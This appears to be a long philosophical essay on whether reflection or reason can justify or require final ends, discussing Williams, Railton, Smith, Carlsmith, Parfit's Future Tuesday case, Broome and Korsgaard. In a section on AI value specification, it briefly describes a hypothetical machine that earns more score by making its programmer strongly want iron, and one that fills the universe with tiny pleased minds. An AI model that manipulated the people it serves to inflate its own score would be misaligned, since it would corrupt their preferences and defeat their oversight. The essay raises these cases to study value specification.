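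Callard faces a problem similar to Hume's dilemma. If a person's new value follows from her old ones, she has only worked out what she already valued. If it doesn't, she seems to have adopted it arbitrarily. Callard answers that the new value sets the standard by which the person judges her present responses. A music student regards her boredom as a failure to hear what is in the music, much as someone learning French judges her mistakes by how a fluent speaker would talk. She looks up to the person she is trying to become, so she doesn't expect that person to satisfy her present tastes.

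A follower of Hume could reply that the student does have an earlier end, which is to appreciate whatever is worth appreciating in music. She would then resemble the agent that wanted to do whatever the envelope described. But she can't use this end to decide what to listen for or to judge whether a new response is an improvement. She relies on her teacher, other listeners and the music for that, and her own judgment changes as she learns. The end explains why she started the class, but not why she was right to come to love one composer rather than another.

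The later value can't fully justify the change either. A recruit to a cult may also find the teachings empty at first, trust the members who say that understanding will come, and years later regard his early doubts as a failure to see. He approves of his new values as firmly as the music lover approves of hers. If she has learned something and he hasn't, it must be because the music had something to appreciate and the teachings didn't, and neither of them can establish that from the strength of their conviction.

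## Defining values by what an agent would want after reflection

The music lover and the cult recruit both approve of the people they have become, so we can't tell from their approval which of them learned something. A popular proposal is to ask what each would value with better information and reasoning. If the recruit would have walked away on learning how the leaders spent his money, he never had good reason to join. On this view, a person's present motives already determine what she should value, even if she can't say what that is, much as arithmetic determines the product of two large numbers before anyone has multiplied them.

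### Williams on reasons and motives

The philosopher Bernard Williams defends a modest version of the idea in *Internal and external reasons* (1979). He holds that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from motives she already has. He calls such reasons internal. An external reason would apply to her whatever her motives were, and Williams doubts that there are any.

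A person's internal reasons can differ from what she happens to want. In Williams's example, a man who wants a gin and tonic is about to mix one from a bottle that actually contains petrol. He thinks he has a reason to drink what is in the bottle, but he doesn't. A person can also have a reason without knowing it, because she is unaware of some fact or of one of her own motives.

For Williams, deliberation can do much more than correct false beliefs. Someone who wants an entertaining evening can make that desire more specific by working out what would entertain her. She can fit two projects together by doing one before the other, or decide which of two conflicting aims matters more to her. Imagination can also change what a person wants. A man who longs to emigrate may picture an ordinary day in the new country and lose the desire, or come to want something he had never thought of. Deliberation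 can start from loyalties, emotional reactions and ways of evaluating things, as well as from desires.

Deliberation can't lead every agent to every goal. In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family insist that he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Bernard Williams thinks Owen has no reason to enlist if no deliberation from his own motives would lead him to do so, whatever his family say.

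Williams argues that people must be able to act on a reason, so a reason must be able to explain what someone does. Owen's family claim he had a reason to enlist even while he had no wish to. That reason can't explain his enlisting unless he comes to believe in it and so acquires a new motive. A rousing speech might have that effect, but the family need it to be true that he would acquire the motive by deliberating correctly. If that deliberation starts from a motive he already has, the reason was internal after all, and Williams can't see what else it would start from.

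Williams accepts that this leaves some cases unsettled, because he sees "no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion". He thinks a good theory of practical reasoning should preserve this vagueness. But *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons* identifies the notion of a "rationally sound" route as where his theory might fail on its own terms. Anyone who defines a person's values by deliberation has to specify which deliberation counts.

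### Four procedures

Richard Brandt, Peter Railton, Michael Smith and John Rawls each gave a more definite answer. In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013) trace the idea back at least to Henry Sidgwick. In 1874, Sidgwick considered equating a man's future good with what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of everything he could do.

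| | What goes in | What corrects it | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt | A person's present desires | Repeated, vivid attention to the relevant facts | The desires that survive or that the process creates |
| Railton | A person and her circumstances | Full and vivid knowledge of both, with no errors of reasoning | What her informed self would want her actual self to want |
| Smith | A person's beliefs and desires | True beliefs, imagination, and a search for the most coherent and unified set of desires | What her fully rational self would want her to do in her actual situation |
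| Rawls | Judgments about particular cases, and general principles | Adjusting each to fit the others | A stable set of judgments and principles |

Brandt called his procedure "cognitive psychotherapy". Suppose a man refuses to consider teaching because his parents sneered at teachers. He repeatedly pictures what teachers do and how they live. If his aversion fades, Brandt counts it as irrational. Brandt wants only facts to change the man's desires, so nobody tells him what is good. The drawback is that an aversion too deep to fade counts as rational, even if it also came from his parents' sneers.

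Railton's version asks what a person's fully informed self would want the actual person to want, because the two have different needs. In Muehlhauser and Williamson's example, someone who wants to see a film has reason to look up the showing times, but her fully informed self already knows them and has no wish to look.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith adds that a rational person looks for a system in her desires. If she wants to help her neighbour, her cousin and a stranger on a train, she may come to want to help people in general, because this desire makes sense of the other three. Smith claims that fully rational people who did this would all end up with the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. If so, Owen's reasons don't depend on the motives he happened to start with, and Williams is wrong to treat reasons as relative to each person. Smith is somewhat encouraged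 that moral argument has tended to produce agreement, but he accepts that people can only find out whether they would converge by arguing.

Hills objects in *Why Prefer a System of Desires* that rational deliberation doesn't require anyone to make her desires systematically justifiable. Someone may want to help her neighbour and her cousin because of who they are, and see no need for a principle that covers both. Even people who want a system may build different ones, because they have different desires to fit into them.

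Rawls called the end state of his procedure reflective equilibrium. Suppose someone believes that lying is always wrong, but also that she should lie to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding. She may amend the principle or give up the judgment, and she keeps making such changes until her principles and judgments agree. Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, asks how much weight she should give to a simple principle against a strong intuition. In physics, she could use whatever balance has tended to produce true theories. But if the equilibrium is what makes her values correct, there is no truth about them beforehand against which to test a balance.

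### Advisers nobody would listen to

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that a fully informed adviser might have no authority over the person she advises. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, describes someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how this feels to them, and with empathy the adviser will want her to stop. But the woman herself has little empathy and may not care what such an adviser wants, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie because an imaginary version of him who loves chocolate would. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's motives include her ideals about what sort of person to be. If the tactless woman would like to be kinder, she has a reason to listen, but if she has no such ideal, Rosati's objection stands.

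Carlsmith imagines being advised by a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, since full information about the universe wouldn't fit in a human head. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. He thinks that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He can't explain why to the original Joe, except to say that the patterns are a bit like happiness and a bit like abstract jazz. The original Joe would agree if he went through the same enhancement. But Carlsmith points out that we could also enhance an ant this way, and few people would say that the result showed what the ant had really valued.

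Other problems arise when the adviser has to compare whole lives. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concludes that the approach is unworkable. He argues that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one may prejudice her experience of another, as having been a gambler might change what it is like to be a monk. The adviser might avoid this by forgetting each life before starting the next and recovering all the memories at the end. But remembering the monastery among hundreds of other lives may be nothing like having lived there, and the process could drive the adviser mad. The adviser might also find the actual person's life so limited by comparison that she thinks the person would be better off dead. Rosati doubts that anyone who could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of callousness would have enough character left to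 prefer either.

Norlin replies that a person's adviser can remain recognisably her if "full information" means only everything she herself is capable of knowing. *Against utilitarianism*, an online outline of Sobel's argument by the blogger Gwern, points out that the argument requires a judge who never errs. A judge who can be wrong can manage with partial knowledge, as people do when they compare two jobs.

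That is a good defence of consulting an imagined adviser, but not of defining a person's good by the adviser's verdict. If the verdict makes something good for her, the verdict can't be wrong, so the philosopher David Enoch asks why the adviser should be well informed. We keep a watch's battery charged because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, the watch would be right even with a flat battery. Sobel answered Enoch, who replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

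For some cases, the best answer is that information prevents mistakes by the person's own standards, as with the man who wanted gin but had a bottle of petrol. But Carlsmith notes that reflection usually does more. In one of his examples, Harriet wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't. Most accounts of her ideal self drop the cruel desire and keep the wish to be rid of it. Yet she has both desires, and learning more about the colleague or herself may not remove either.

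### A question the agent cannot print out

Researchers who worry about very powerful AI took up these theories because they found it hard to write human values down. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, consider what would happen if such a machine enforced one moral theory exactly. A machine told to maximise pleasure might fill the universe with tiny minds that repeat a single pleasant experience. Muehlhauser and Helm recommend looking instead at what people would want under ideal conditions.

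Telling a machine "do what I want" is not enough, because the machine could change what its programmer wants. In *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a machine that scores 20 if its programmer weakly wants X and there are 20 units of X, and 60 if the programmer strongly wants Y and there are 30 units of Y. It scores nothing for making things the programmer doesn't want. If X is scarce and Y is iron atoms, the machine will do best by making the programmer strongly want iron. A ban on changing the programmer wouldn't work, since even talking to people changes them.

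Yudkowsky compares two calculators. When someone presses 2, + and 3, the first is built to answer "What is 2 + 3?" The second is built to answer "What does this calculator display when someone presses those keys?", so whatever it displays is correct. He thinks people are like the first, because they don't see taking a pill that would make them love iron as an easy way to improve the future. When a person wonders what she should do, she is asking something like how to keep her friends safe, how everyone can have more fun, and a thousand other things. She can't state the whole question, but it is built into the way she thinks. Arguments may change even her final ends, and the question helps determine which arguments persuade her.

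The philosopher Toby Ord asked in a comment where this question comes from. If it is fixed by what a person would want after hearing the best arguments, Yudkowsky's view is close to Railton's or Smith's. If it is fixed by how she thinks today, a later change in her thinking gives "should" a new meaning, and she can't say that she used to be wrong. A comment on another Yudkowsky essay, *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics*, describes a difference between moral reasoning and arithmetic. Someone who doubts her calculator's answer to 19 × 103 can lay out 103 rows of 19 pebbles and count to 1,957, but someone who doubts her moral reasoning can examine only the reasoning itself.

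In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful machine should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which he described as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up together for longer. The machine would act on these extrapolated wishes where they agree. He explains the basic step in a comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's article. Suppose someone reaches for a glass of bleach that she thinks is water. An accurate model of her decisions predicts that she will drink it. If the machine can separate her values from her beliefs in the model, it can replace her beliefs with its own more accurate ones and run the model again. The model then predicts that she will refuse the glass. Yudkowsky admits that a real person's mind is too messy for this to be simple. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that her behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish her values from her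 mistakes.

Muehlhauser and Williamson stress that the proposal is a way of finding out what people value, not a definition of it. It therefore doesn't have to give a perfect answer in every case.

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered something closer to a definition. He defined the machine's utility function as whatever function a particular person would write down after as much reflection as she likes. He starts with a mathematical description of how she would respond to anything she might see or hear, then imagines her in a simulated environment with an enormously powerful computer and no time limit. There she can study, consult simulated colleagues and build better tools for thinking before she writes the function.

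Nobody has to run this simulation. The machine can treat the result as an unknown mathematical fact, like a distant digit of pi, and look for evidence about it. It might soon be confident that she wouldn't reward killing everyone, long before it could work out anything subtler. Like Bostrom's envelope, the definition has the advantage that nothing the machine does can change what the imaginary person would write. The machine has one fixed utility function from the start, although neither the machine nor the person can state it yet.

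This only moves the problem to the person in the simulation. Even if she spends a thousand years thinking, what she writes at the end may depend on what she thought about in the first week.

### Three commitments and a piano

Suppose Ana promised her grandmother, who has since died, that she would never sell the family piano. Ana holds three commitments:

- She owes it to her grandmother to keep the piano.
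- People owe things only to those whose lives can still go better or worse.
- Nothing can make a dead person's life go better or worse.

Ana hasn't yet noticed that her three commitments are inconsistent together, though any two of them are consistent. When she reflects, she combines two of them, accepts what follows, and gives up anything that conflicts with that conclusion.

| What she combines first | What she concludes | What she gives up |
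|---|---|---|
| The promise and the limit on what people owe | Her grandmother's life can still go better or worse | The view that nothing affects the dead |
| The promise and the view that nothing affects the dead | People can owe things to those whose lives are over | The limit on what people owe |
| The limit on what people owe and the view that nothing affects the dead | She owes her grandmother nothing | The promise |

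She keeps the piano in two cases and feels free to sell it in the other. In all three, she starts with the same commitments, knows the same facts and follows the same rule. Each result is consistent, so no conflict remains to make her reconsider. The effects may also spread. If she gives up the limit on what people owe, for instance, she may begin to wonder what she owes her more distant ancestors.

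Ana could try to avoid this by considering all three commitments together and dropping the one she holds least firmly. If their strengths are 6 for the promise, 5.5 for the limit on what people owe, and 5 for the view about the dead, she would drop the view about the dead. But people often grow more attached to an idea after relying on it. Suppose relying on a commitment adds 2 to its strength, and Ana begins by combining the limit with the view about the dead. Those two rise to 7.5 and 7, so she drops the promise, which is still at 6, although it was the strongest at the start. If relying on a commitment added less than 0.5, she would drop the view about the dead whatever order she combined them in. The order matters when reflection changes the strengths by a large amount compared with their initial differences.

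Carlsmith gives an example of a larger change. Suppose a certain novel regularly turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no false statements or bad logic. An altruist who learns that it would do the same to her may reasonably call this brainwashing, even though she would say after reading it that it had opened her eyes. In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky includes in morality the arguments "that would sway us if we heard them", but the altruist needs to know whether being swayed by the novel would count for or against it.

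### Choosing among the endings

Perhaps these differences would disappear if Ana thought for long enough, because she would come across the other orders of reasoning and settle on the same answer from any starting point. New facts can bring people to agree, as when everyone who learns what is in the glass refuses to drink. But in *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith calls convergence among human beings a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He quotes Yudkowsky's argument that reality "hits back" at false beliefs but not at unwanted utility functions, so a mind sorting out its values could settle on many different ones. Yudkowsky was writing about AI, but Carlsmith asks why the argument shouldn't apply to people, whose values are also a tangle. Two utilitarians may agree about nearly every ordinary choice, but if one cares about creating happiness and the other only about preventing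 suffering, the first's ideal world could be full of bliss and the second's could have nobody in it.

If Ana instead lets her own attitudes choose the procedure, she may be as divided about how to reflect as she is about the piano. She can't settle that by reflecting in the best way, because she hasn't decided which way is best. A committee that disagrees about voting rules has the same problem if it tries to vote on them. She also can't rely on which procedure she would endorse afterwards, since successful brainwashing ends with the victim's endorsement too. And she can always imagine a more careful procedure than the one she picks, with more time or more copies of herself to check each step.

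Christiano, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, suggests taking "baby steps". Ana might first imagine herself rested and free of money worries, then trust that version to choose the next improvement, and so on. This avoids a sudden leap to something like galaxy Joe. Christiano grants that even the early steps involve value judgments and may shift the balance between her conflicting desires. He now thinks that what an idealised self would judge good is a useful guide to what is good but doesn't work as a definition.

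Muehlhauser and Williamson favour a parliament, an idea they take from Bostrom. A machine would simulate versions of a person who had developed in different ways and let some of them vote and bargain. No member has to live every life, so none needs Sobel's amnesia, but none can compare all the lives either. They note that the choice of members matters, because if most possible versions had gone mad, a random selection would give the mad a majority.

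Ana's case also shows that a parliament's verdict can depend on what its members vote on. Suppose her parliament has one member for each row of the table. If they vote on the piano, they keep it by two to one. If they vote on the three commitments one at a time, each passes by two to one, because each member has given up a different one. The parliament has then endorsed the same inconsistent set that Ana started with. Somebody must decide what the members vote on, and that decision can't come from their votes.

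A more relaxed reply is to accept that reflection has no single outcome. Carlsmith remarks that hardly any of his plausible ideal selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him even if those selves disagree about much else. A commenter on Gwern's outline adds that when a person's informed selves recommend different lives, the lives may be incomparable. An account of someone's good may not have to rank every life, just as an account of baldness doesn't have to classify every head. This approach works like the rule that ranks one option above another only when every utility function agrees, and it also gives no guidance where they disagree. All three versions of Ana may agree that she shouldn't burn the piano for fun but disagree about selling it, and she still has to decide whether to sell.

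Carlsmith concludes that the agent has to choose, and that the choice will partly make her who she is. He describes a friend who worried that his ideal self might turn out to be a villain like Voldemort. Carlsmith thinks the friend could refuse to follow that self, because what he would become under certain conditions is only one more fact for him to respond to. Carlsmith finds it useful to consult imaginary versions of himself who have seen more of the world, but he treats them as advisers he may overrule.

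If nothing makes such a choice correct, it may seem no better than tossing a coin. Carlsmith admits that he has no worked-out answer, but he points out that someone who tosses a coin between two identical bales of hay doesn't care which she gets, whereas Ana may care a great deal. She might decide to be a person who stays loyal to the dead, and so give up her belief that people owe things only to those whose lives can still change. Williams would call this deliberation, since it starts from a loyalty she already has. But deliberating from that belief instead would have been just as sound, and would have led her to sell the piano.

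## Whether reason can rule out or require a final end

Ana can reason soundly to either keeping or selling the piano, so deliberating from her own commitments doesn't settle what she should do. But reason may still rule out some final ends, or require others, whatever commitments a person starts from. Hume denied both, and held that even preferring the end of the world to a scratched finger is not contrary to reason. Many philosophers find this absurd and have tried to show where he went wrong. But his view has modern defenders, whose case doesn't depend on his claim that passions represent nothing.

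### Two men and an aspirin

Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, imagines a man who has a toothache and wants to be rid of it. He knows that only aspirin would help and that taking it wouldn't interfere with anything else he wants, yet he sees no reason to take it. We would suspect that he had a more serious problem than the toothache. But if someone correctly believed that taking an aspirin would satisfy no desire he has ever had or ever will have, and asked why he should take one, we would have nothing to tell him. So whether someone has a reason to do something seems to depend on whether it would satisfy a desire of his.

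This is plausible only if a desire is more than a tendency to act. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a person disposed to turn on any radio that is off, and couldn't see how this disposition gave the person any reason to turn one on. Fehige agrees. For him, to desire something is roughly to be disposed, when one pictures it fully and with a clear head, to feel pleased at the thought of it, or at least more pleased than at the thought of its opposite. A child who delights in the thought of a new bicycle therefore wants it, but Quinn's person need not feel anything about radios, and so need not want them on.

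On this definition, people can be wrong about their own ends. Fehige borrows Richardson's example of a politician who plans to help homeless people to impress voters. As the politician thinks about how they live, the idea of using them disgusts him, and he comes to want to help them whether or not he wins. Richardson says that the politician has acquired a new final end by deliberating, whereas Fehige says he has discovered what his ends already were. A critic could object that Fehige's definition of desire hides the role of reason. Fehige replies that if a man would lose a desire as soon as he looked harder at its object, it is hard to say in what sense he ever desired it. This is a good reply about desires that fade, but it is less convincing about the politician's new concern, because it implies that he had this concern even during the years when he never thought about the homeless.

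Fehige also argues from what is good for people. A dying writer struggles to finish a book she wants people to read after her death, and someone throws the manuscript away as soon as she dies. Fehige thinks this harms her, although she never feels it. He concludes that a person's good consists in getting what she wants, including pleasure, which he thinks everyone wants. He then argues that since it is irrational not to do what one believes is best for oneself, it must be rational to do what one believes will best satisfy one's desires. The weak step is equating a person's good with what she wants. Someone who ruins her health nursing a stranger may be doing what she most wants, but few people would say it was good for her.

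If Fehige is right, no desire is better or worse than another because of what it is a desire for. On this view, it is not irrational to want, for its own sake, to count blades of grass, own a saucer of mud or drink paint. Someone who wants to drink paint has a reason not to only if doing so would frustrate her other desires, as it would if she also wants to stay alive. It can also be rational to change one's desires. A man in love with a woman who will never love him would do well to get over her, because he would then have more desires that he could satisfy.

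### A rule with nothing beneath it

Critics of instrumentalism argue that it can't explain where reasons come from. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, sets out three claims that instrumentalists seem to accept:

- Reason endorses a thing only because it serves an agent's ends.
- An end can give an agent reason to take the means only if there is a reason for the end.
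- There are no reasons for or against ultimate ends in themselves.

Together they imply that reason endorses nothing. An instrumentalist could add that people ought to pursue their ends, but this is not a claim about means, so she would have to justify it some other way. Korsgaard and Quinn both raise this objection.

Hubin gives up the claim that an end must have a reason. He compares ends to the basic rules of a legal system. A statute is valid because a legislature passed it under some more basic law, and this chain has to stop somewhere. The legal theorist Hans Kelsen thought that lawyers must presuppose the validity of the most basic law. H. L. A. Hart replied that people use the basic rule to tell valid laws from invalid ones, so the rule itself is neither valid nor invalid, and people just accept it. Hart compared the rule to the metal bar in Paris that once served as the final test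 of whether anything was a metre long. Someone who says that we assume the bar is correct but can't prove it misunderstands what the bar is for.

For Hubin, an agent's ultimate ends have the same role. They are brute facts about her psychology, and calling an act "rationally advisable" for her just means that it is suitably related to them. He therefore thinks the rule that she should take the means to her ends has no deeper basis and doesn't need one.

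Under this theory, people can still make mistakes. In Hubin's example, Amelia wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother and tries to achieve this by keeping the peace. In fact, her mother will change only if Amelia stands up to her, so Amelia's own end gives her reason to stop keeping the peace. If the relationship is hopeless and she can't stop putting effort into it, she even has reason to stop caring about it, for the sake of her other ends.

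Hubin accepts that this makes reasons less impressive than many people would like. A committed Nazi has reasons, in this sense, to do what serves Nazi ends, and Hubin would urge him to act against those reasons. So the theory describes what a person has reason to do given her ends, but not what she should do, all things considered. This protects it from Korsgaard's and Quinn's objections, but it also means that a philosopher who thinks some ends are better supported than others need not disagree with Hubin, because she can say she is asking a different question.

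### Whether maximising is an end

Fehige's standard goes further than Hubin's, because it requires people to revise their desires so that more of them are satisfied. In *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, Adrian Piper asks what kind of standard this could be. Her example is Sylvester, who judges that he would be happier overall as a rich dentist than as a poet and ranks his ends accordingly. He then finds himself writing poems, going to readings and publishing a little magazine while he neglects his practice, and he regrets the dental work and the cruises he is giving up.

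If we say that poetry must have had the highest utility for Sylvester because he chose it, then everyone maximises utility whatever they do, and maximising is not an end that anyone could pursue or fail to achieve. If we say instead that he failed to maximise utility, then maximising is a real end, and he can ask why he should have it. As Piper observes, telling him that maximising utility would maximise utility doesn't answer his question, and the theory provides no other kind of reason. She concludes that maximising utility is either a rationally arbitrary final end or "not an end at all".

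Piper adds that an agent couldn't consistently rank this end above all her others. To do so, the agent would have to compare what she would lose by keeping it with what she would lose by giving it up, but she can't give up a standard that applies to every choice. Piper thinks people value maximising utility as one thing among others, and may sometimes have good reason to sacrifice it.

A decision theorist can accept that maximising utility is not an end. Carroll's regress suggests that a rule for acting on one's ends need not be one of them. The rule still excludes some patterns of choice, such as circular preferences, though it does not exclude Sylvester's single choice.

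This answer doesn't help Fehige. Someone can have consistent preferences and still love a person who will never love him back. If he should swap that desire for one he can satisfy, the reason must be that more satisfaction is better, since his preferences are already consistent. That is the kind of end Piper wants someone to justify.

The instrumentalist who relies only on consistency has a different problem. In *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, Piper gives the example of someone whose end is to spend his evenings howling at the moon. This seems plainly irrational, yet a theory that only requires him to maximise utility can't explain why. An instrumentalist might reply that it seems irrational because we assume the howler also wants sleep and friendly neighbours. Derek Parfit devised an example that leaves less room for this reply.

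### Pain on a future Tuesday

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a passage that Petersen quotes, Parfit describes a man who cares about the quality of all his future experiences except pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. During each Tuesday, he minds pain as much as anyone. Offered an agonising operation next Tuesday or a much less painful one next Wednesday, he chooses Tuesday. His indifference is simply a fact about him, and he has no false beliefs, such as that pain hurts less on Tuesdays.

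A man who gives no weight to pain on future Tuesdays can still have consistent preferences. Suppose an operation would cause him pain measuring 9 on Tuesday or 2 on Wednesday. He counts these as 0 and 2, so he chooses Tuesday. If he treats gambles the same way, his preferences satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Parfit concludes that some preferences are irrational in themselves, because the name of the day on which a pain occurs is no reason to care less about it.

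An instrumentalist who counts only present desires has to say that the man chooses well. To keep his own account simple, Fehige also counts people's past and future desires. By this rule, the man is making a mistake, because on Tuesday he will badly want the pain to stop. But his present desires don't support this requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that it may be hard to stop there. If reason requires a person to be impartial between his present and future desires, why not also between his own desires and other people's?

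Fehige's definition of desire suggests another reply. He argues that nobody can fully imagine a pleasant state without feeling some of the pleasure, so everyone wants pleasure to some extent. If the same is true of pain, the man would find it unpleasant to imagine Tuesday's agony fully, so by Fehige's definition he wants to avoid it. But imagining a pain probably doesn't require feeling it. People can imagine a toothache vividly enough to book a dentist's appointment without their teeth hurting.

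Sharon Street defends the indifferent agent in a 2009 paper by describing such a person's life in more detail. Petersen recounts her example of Hortense, who schedules painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. Hortense knows that when Tuesday comes, she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the clinic by force. The plan has to work even though she will know every detail of it on Tuesday. Hortense could avoid all this by paying for the anaesthetic, but then she would behave like everyone else.

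In Street's version, Hortense seems crazy because she is at war with herself. Petersen goes further and argues that she is bad at pursuing her ends. He thinks she in effect changes her final goals twice a week, which goes against Bostrom's argument for goal preservation. But Hortense may have no way to prevent the change. She may be like Alice the werewolf, whose two selves could each be pursuing their own ends as well as possible. If Hortense could lock herself into the clinic on Monday night, there would be no struggle, and her Monday self would get what she wanted with little trouble. We might still think there was something wrong with not caring about Tuesday's pain.

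Street also considers Indy, an agent who is still indifferent to pain when Tuesday comes. As part of a regular psychological cycle, he spends each Tuesday detached from pain, like a Buddhist monk who can detach himself from the pain of hot coals. He doesn't really suffer on Tuesdays, so it is sensible of him to schedule his operations then.

*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) objects that Indy is indifferent to pain on Tuesdays only because it feels different to him then, whereas Parfit's example requires that pain feel the same on any day. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that he no longer minded pain and infer that it was Tuesday. The post proposes a test in which he must choose between moderate suffering on a Wednesday and intense suffering on a Tuesday, during which a machine makes him believe it is Wednesday and so prevents his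 usual detachment. If he chooses Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays, and if he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable.

Parfit's example is a good test because it removes both the struggle with a later self and the difference in how the pain feels. It leaves only the judgment that it would be irrational to choose the greater suffering because of the day it falls on. Most people would agree, but an instrumentalist can reply that we are only finding it impossible to imagine caring in that way. The example therefore shows that an instrumentalist has to accept that even this preference is not irrational, but it doesn't give her an argument for rejecting that conclusion.

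### Maurice's holidays

John Broome tries to provide such an argument from a view most instrumentalists already hold. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), he distinguishes extreme Humeans, who think people may rationally have any preferences at all, from moderate Humeans, who think no single preference is irrational but some combinations are. Most defenders of decision theory who follow Hume are moderates, and Broome argues that their position is unstable.

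His example, which Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out step by step, is a man called Maurice. Maurice prefers a trip to Rome to a mountaineering trip, and prefers staying at home to Rome. So by transitivity he should prefer home to mountaineering, but he prefers mountaineering to home. When someone accuses him of inconsistency, Maurice explains that staying at home after turning down the mountains would make him look like a coward, whereas staying at home after turning down Rome would not. He therefore sees four outcomes instead of three, and a utility function fits them easily:

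| Maurice's choice | What he takes | What he turns down |
|---|---|---|
| Home or Rome | Home, having turned down Rome (4) | Rome (3) |
| Rome or mountaineering | Rome (3) | Mountaineering (2) |
| Home or mountaineering | Mountaineering (2) | Home, having turned down mountaineering (1) |

We often accept explanations like this. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a guest takes one of two pieces of fruit and leaves the other for her host. She takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but out of politeness she takes a small apple over a big one. Hubin describes a man who pays a dollar to move from a jacuzzi to a sauna, another to move to the swimming pool, and a third to return to the jacuzzi. He behaves just like the stamp collector, but nobody thinks he is foolish, because he wanted some time in each.

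But anyone can do the same with any preferences. Suppose Maurice labels every option with the alternative he would be turning down. His three options become six outcomes, each appearing in only one choice. Transitivity applies only when two preferences have an outcome in common, so it no longer rules out anything he might choose. Broome uses the same emptiness objection to reach a conclusion about reason. Transitivity has force only if something prevents Maurice from drawing distinctions whenever they suit him.

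Broome offers two ways to do this. Maurice could count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or he could draw as many distinctions as he liked, but reason would require him to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in that way. Under either rule, reason forbids some preferences because of what they are preferences for. Under the second rule, it could also be irrational for Parfit's man to prefer one pain to another because of the day it falls on. Broome concludes that a moderate Humean must either become extreme or stop being a Humean.

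James Dreier defends the moderate by appealing to what Maurice cares about. If Maurice minds looking like a coward, the two ways of staying at home are different outcomes for him. If he hadn't noticed that his preferences formed a circle, or doesn't care what he turned down, his preferences are inconsistent. Dreier suggests testing this by asking Maurice to compare going mountaineering with turning down Rome to stay at home. He could never face that choice, because staying at home when mountaineering was on offer would mean turning it down too. But if cowardice is what bothers him, he should prefer home.

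Mamou objects that the test can give the wrong answer. Mauricette has the same three preferences as Maurice, but for a different reason. She loves skiing and loves Rome even more, but she gets homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home. Her preferences make sense, yet she prefers mountaineering to home whatever else she has turned down, so she fails the test. Dreier could ask about every possible comparison, including the two ways of going to Rome. Mamou thinks it is implausible to ask so much of people. But a person can have consistent preferences without checking them, just as she can have consistent beliefs without listing them all.

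Mamou's own reply is that decision theory assumes a description of the outcomes that includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice's preferences are inconsistent if three outcomes are enough to describe what he cares about and consistent if it takes four, but he can't claim that both descriptions are complete. Deciding which one is right falls outside decision theory, so Broome can't blame moderate Humeans for having no rule about it. Mamou admits that this protects them only within decision theory, because reason might still limit what people may care about before anyone describes the outcomes.

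An experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, which Mamou also discusses, shows how a Humean can find people inconsistent by their own standards. Subjects are asked to imagine a disease that will kill 600 people. Most would rather save 200 for certain than take a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. But most would also rather take a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 die than let 400 die for certain. If only deaths matter, both questions offer the same options. Someone who cared about the difference between "200 will be saved" and "400 will die" could defend both answers, but few people would want to say they cared more about the wording than the lives.

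Broome is right that something must limit the distinctions Maurice can draw. Whether the limit has to come from reason depends on what a preference is. If preferences are just dispositions to choose, there is no further fact about what Maurice cares about, and he can always redescribe his choices to escape criticism. But if preferences are states of mind that cause his choices, he either minds looking like a coward or he doesn't, and he may be wrong or lying about it. On this second view, a Humean can keep transitivity without saying what anyone ought to care about, but she must accept that someone could sincerely care whether a pain occurs on a Tuesday.

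### What acting commits an agent to

Even if Broome were right, his rules would only forbid certain preferences and wouldn't require anyone to want anything. Korsgaard hopes to show that reason does require some ends, without assuming that there are facts about value for us to discover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her view as a form of constructivism, on which the principles of practical reason bind us because we commit ourselves to them "in willing anything at all".

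In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard starts from the fact that people can step back from any desire and ask whether to act on it. They need a reason to decide, and Korsgaard thinks they find their reasons in their ideas of who they are, such as a mother, a doctor or a citizen. They could give up any one of these identities, but not all of them, because they would then have no reason to do anything. They need such identities because they are human, and humans can't act without reasons. So if they treat anything as a reason, they must value their own humanity. Korsgaard then argues that reasons are not private to each person, so people must also value the humanity of others. If this argument works, anyone who acts at all has already accepted the basis of morality.

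Gibbard replied to Korsgaard with the example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. This Caligula acts for reasons, since he does things because they will cause pain. He needs to be able to reflect and choose, but he can value this ability merely as a means, because he would cause less suffering without it. He could even accept that reasons are not private, and hope that everyone else will be cruel too.

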